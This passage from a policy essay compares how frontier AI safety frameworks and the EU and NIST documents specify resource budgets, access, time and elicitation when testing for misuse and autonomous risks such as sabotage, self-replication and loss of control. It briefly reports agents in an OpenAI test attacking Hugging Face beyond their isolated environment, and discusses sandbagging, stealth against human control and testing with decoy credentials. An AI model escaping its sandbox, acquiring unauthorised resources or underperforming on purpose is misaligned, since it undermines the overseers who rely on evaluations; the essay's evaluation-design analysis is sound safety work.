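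The two weapons thresholds in the April version describe the actor's skill and roughly what resources the actor has, but give no dollar amounts or deadline. One evaluator could take "moderately resourced" to mean $100,000 and another $10 million. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for strong arguments instead, which lets them choose a budget suited to each model but makes their results harder to compare.

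The sabotage threshold accounts for an AI system's starting access better than OpenAI's definitions do. It depends on how much the company relies on the system and what the system can reach, so a model could cross it without further training if its developer gave it more permissions. The threshold fits an agent inside the company, but none of the four thresholds describes an agent that leaves the company and pays its own expenses.

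Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes something close to a spending limit. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. If those employees cost $400 million a year, an AI replacement would presumably still count at $2 billion. A model can also meet the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In both cases the company supplies the compute, so a model could meet the threshold without being able to pay for its own servers.

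Recent assessments suggest that Anthropic relies less on inability claims than it used to. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage.

The August report lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as "Autonomy threat model 1", and its argument has eight main claims. Only one is about what the models can't do, and it says they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would catch them. Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, so the starting access that matters most for its models is the access the company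 has given them.

### What "match" requires in the EU's code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods to avoid underestimating a model and to guard against deliberate underperformance. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the misuse actors in the scenario could realistically achieve and the context in which developers expect people to use the model, including its tools and agent software.

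For misuse, this requirement is fairly clear once the developer has chosen an actor. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can fine-tune the model, the evaluators have to fine-tune it too. Under the code, the developer decides how large the group is and how much money it has.

The code covers risks that involve no human actor. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess and mentions self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources. In these cases there is no actor to match, so only the second half of the requirement applies, and evaluators have to reproduce the expected context of use. For an agent that reviews a company's source code, they would provide the same logins, software and token allowance that it has in deployment.

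That covers the access a system starts with but not the resources it acquires later. OpenAI expected the agents that attacked Hugging Face to stay in an isolated test environment. A test that matched this expectation and blocked every attempt to leave would have shown nothing about what the agents could reach outside.

A better reading of "match" for autonomy is that evaluators should copy the agent's starting access and then let it try to obtain more. They could do this safely by leaving decoy passwords and fake payment details in the test environment. If the agent uses a decoy key for a service worth $200 a day, evaluators can add $200 a day to its allowance until a real owner would probably have cancelled the key. They should also let the agent run for as long as it would normally work before a person checked on it. The code doesn't explicitly require any of this, but its general duty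 to avoid underestimating the model could support it.

### Google DeepMind and NIST

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, roughly describes the resources of malicious users. Its threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for actors with low to medium resources. Its misalignment threshold concerns whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google DeepMind can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Stealth belongs in an autonomy budget because it affects how long an agent can act before someone stops it, but the threshold doesn't mention the agent's money or permissions.

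Google DeepMind also has a threshold for automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a roughly comparable total cost. A system that cost three times as much as the people it replaced would probably miss this threshold but fall within Anthropic's factor of five. The two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally skilled systems because they allow different spending.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which the US standards agency NIST issued as a second draft in January 2025, covers only deliberate misuse, not AI systems acting on their own. It advises developers to identify who might misuse a model and to consider those actors' resources and expertise when measuring the risk. Like the EU, NIST leaves the figures to the developer.

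### An inability claim in two lines

A developer could state all the missing assumptions briefly. The claims below concern an imaginary model and a practice network with the defences of a well-run hospital, and all the figures are invented.

- **Misuse:** Three criminals with ordinary programming skills, a paid account for the model and $20,000 have less than a 5% chance of taking control of the network within 30 days. Testers removed the model's refusals and used the best available agent software, and the attack still failed with $60,000 and 90 days.
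- **Autonomy:** An agent with the logins of its normal coding job, 50 million tokens a day and no money has less than a 5% chance of taking control of the network within 30 days, even with whatever it obtains on the way. Testers removed refusals, fine-tuned the agent on three demonstrations and added no tools, and it still failed with 150 million tokens a day and 90 days.

The three demonstrations are meant to reveal a skill the agent may already have. The threefold increases are the safety margin, and a developer who expects agent software to improve rapidly might want a larger one. The table shows how much of this information three of the published documents contain.

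| Item | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Anthropic's thresholds, version 3.1 | EU code, Appendix 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actor | Novice or expert in biology; nobody specific in cybersecurity | Person with a basic technical background; expert-backed team | Left to the developer |
| AI system's starting access | Unspecified tools and equipment | "Extensive access to sensitive assets" | The tools and software of expected use |
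| Spending limit | None | Within a factor of five of staff costs, for automated research only | None |
| Time | For self-improvement only | As a rate of research progress only | None |
| Elicitation | Few refusals and the best agent software; fine-tuning if users could do it | Not part of the thresholds | Must match misuse actors and expected use |
| Safety margin | No figure | No figure | No figure |

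Another section of the EU code requires safety margins but doesn't set their size. None of the three documents gives a general probability of success below which a model counts as unable to do something.

Developers can reasonably leave budget figures out of a framework. Prices and agent software change within months, so a fixed sum would soon be out of date, and attackers might learn from it how much they need to spend. But developers could put the figures in the report on each model, where they would describe a completed test. If a figure would help attackers, the developer could give it only to regulators and outside reviewers.

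Cost is a more serious obstacle. If an attack worked 5% of the time, 59 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. So testers who want to be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 5% need 59 failed attempts in a row. With $n$ failures and no successes, the highest chance they can't rule out is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At $60,000 each, 59 attempts could cost up to $3.54 million. For misuse, these attempts would also cover the $20,000 budget, but an agent acting on its own needs separate runs at its normal allowance, since extra resources can make an AI system do worse. A developer who could afford only 20 attempts, and saw them all fail, could make the weaker claim that the chance of success is below about 14%, and readers would know how much testing supports it.
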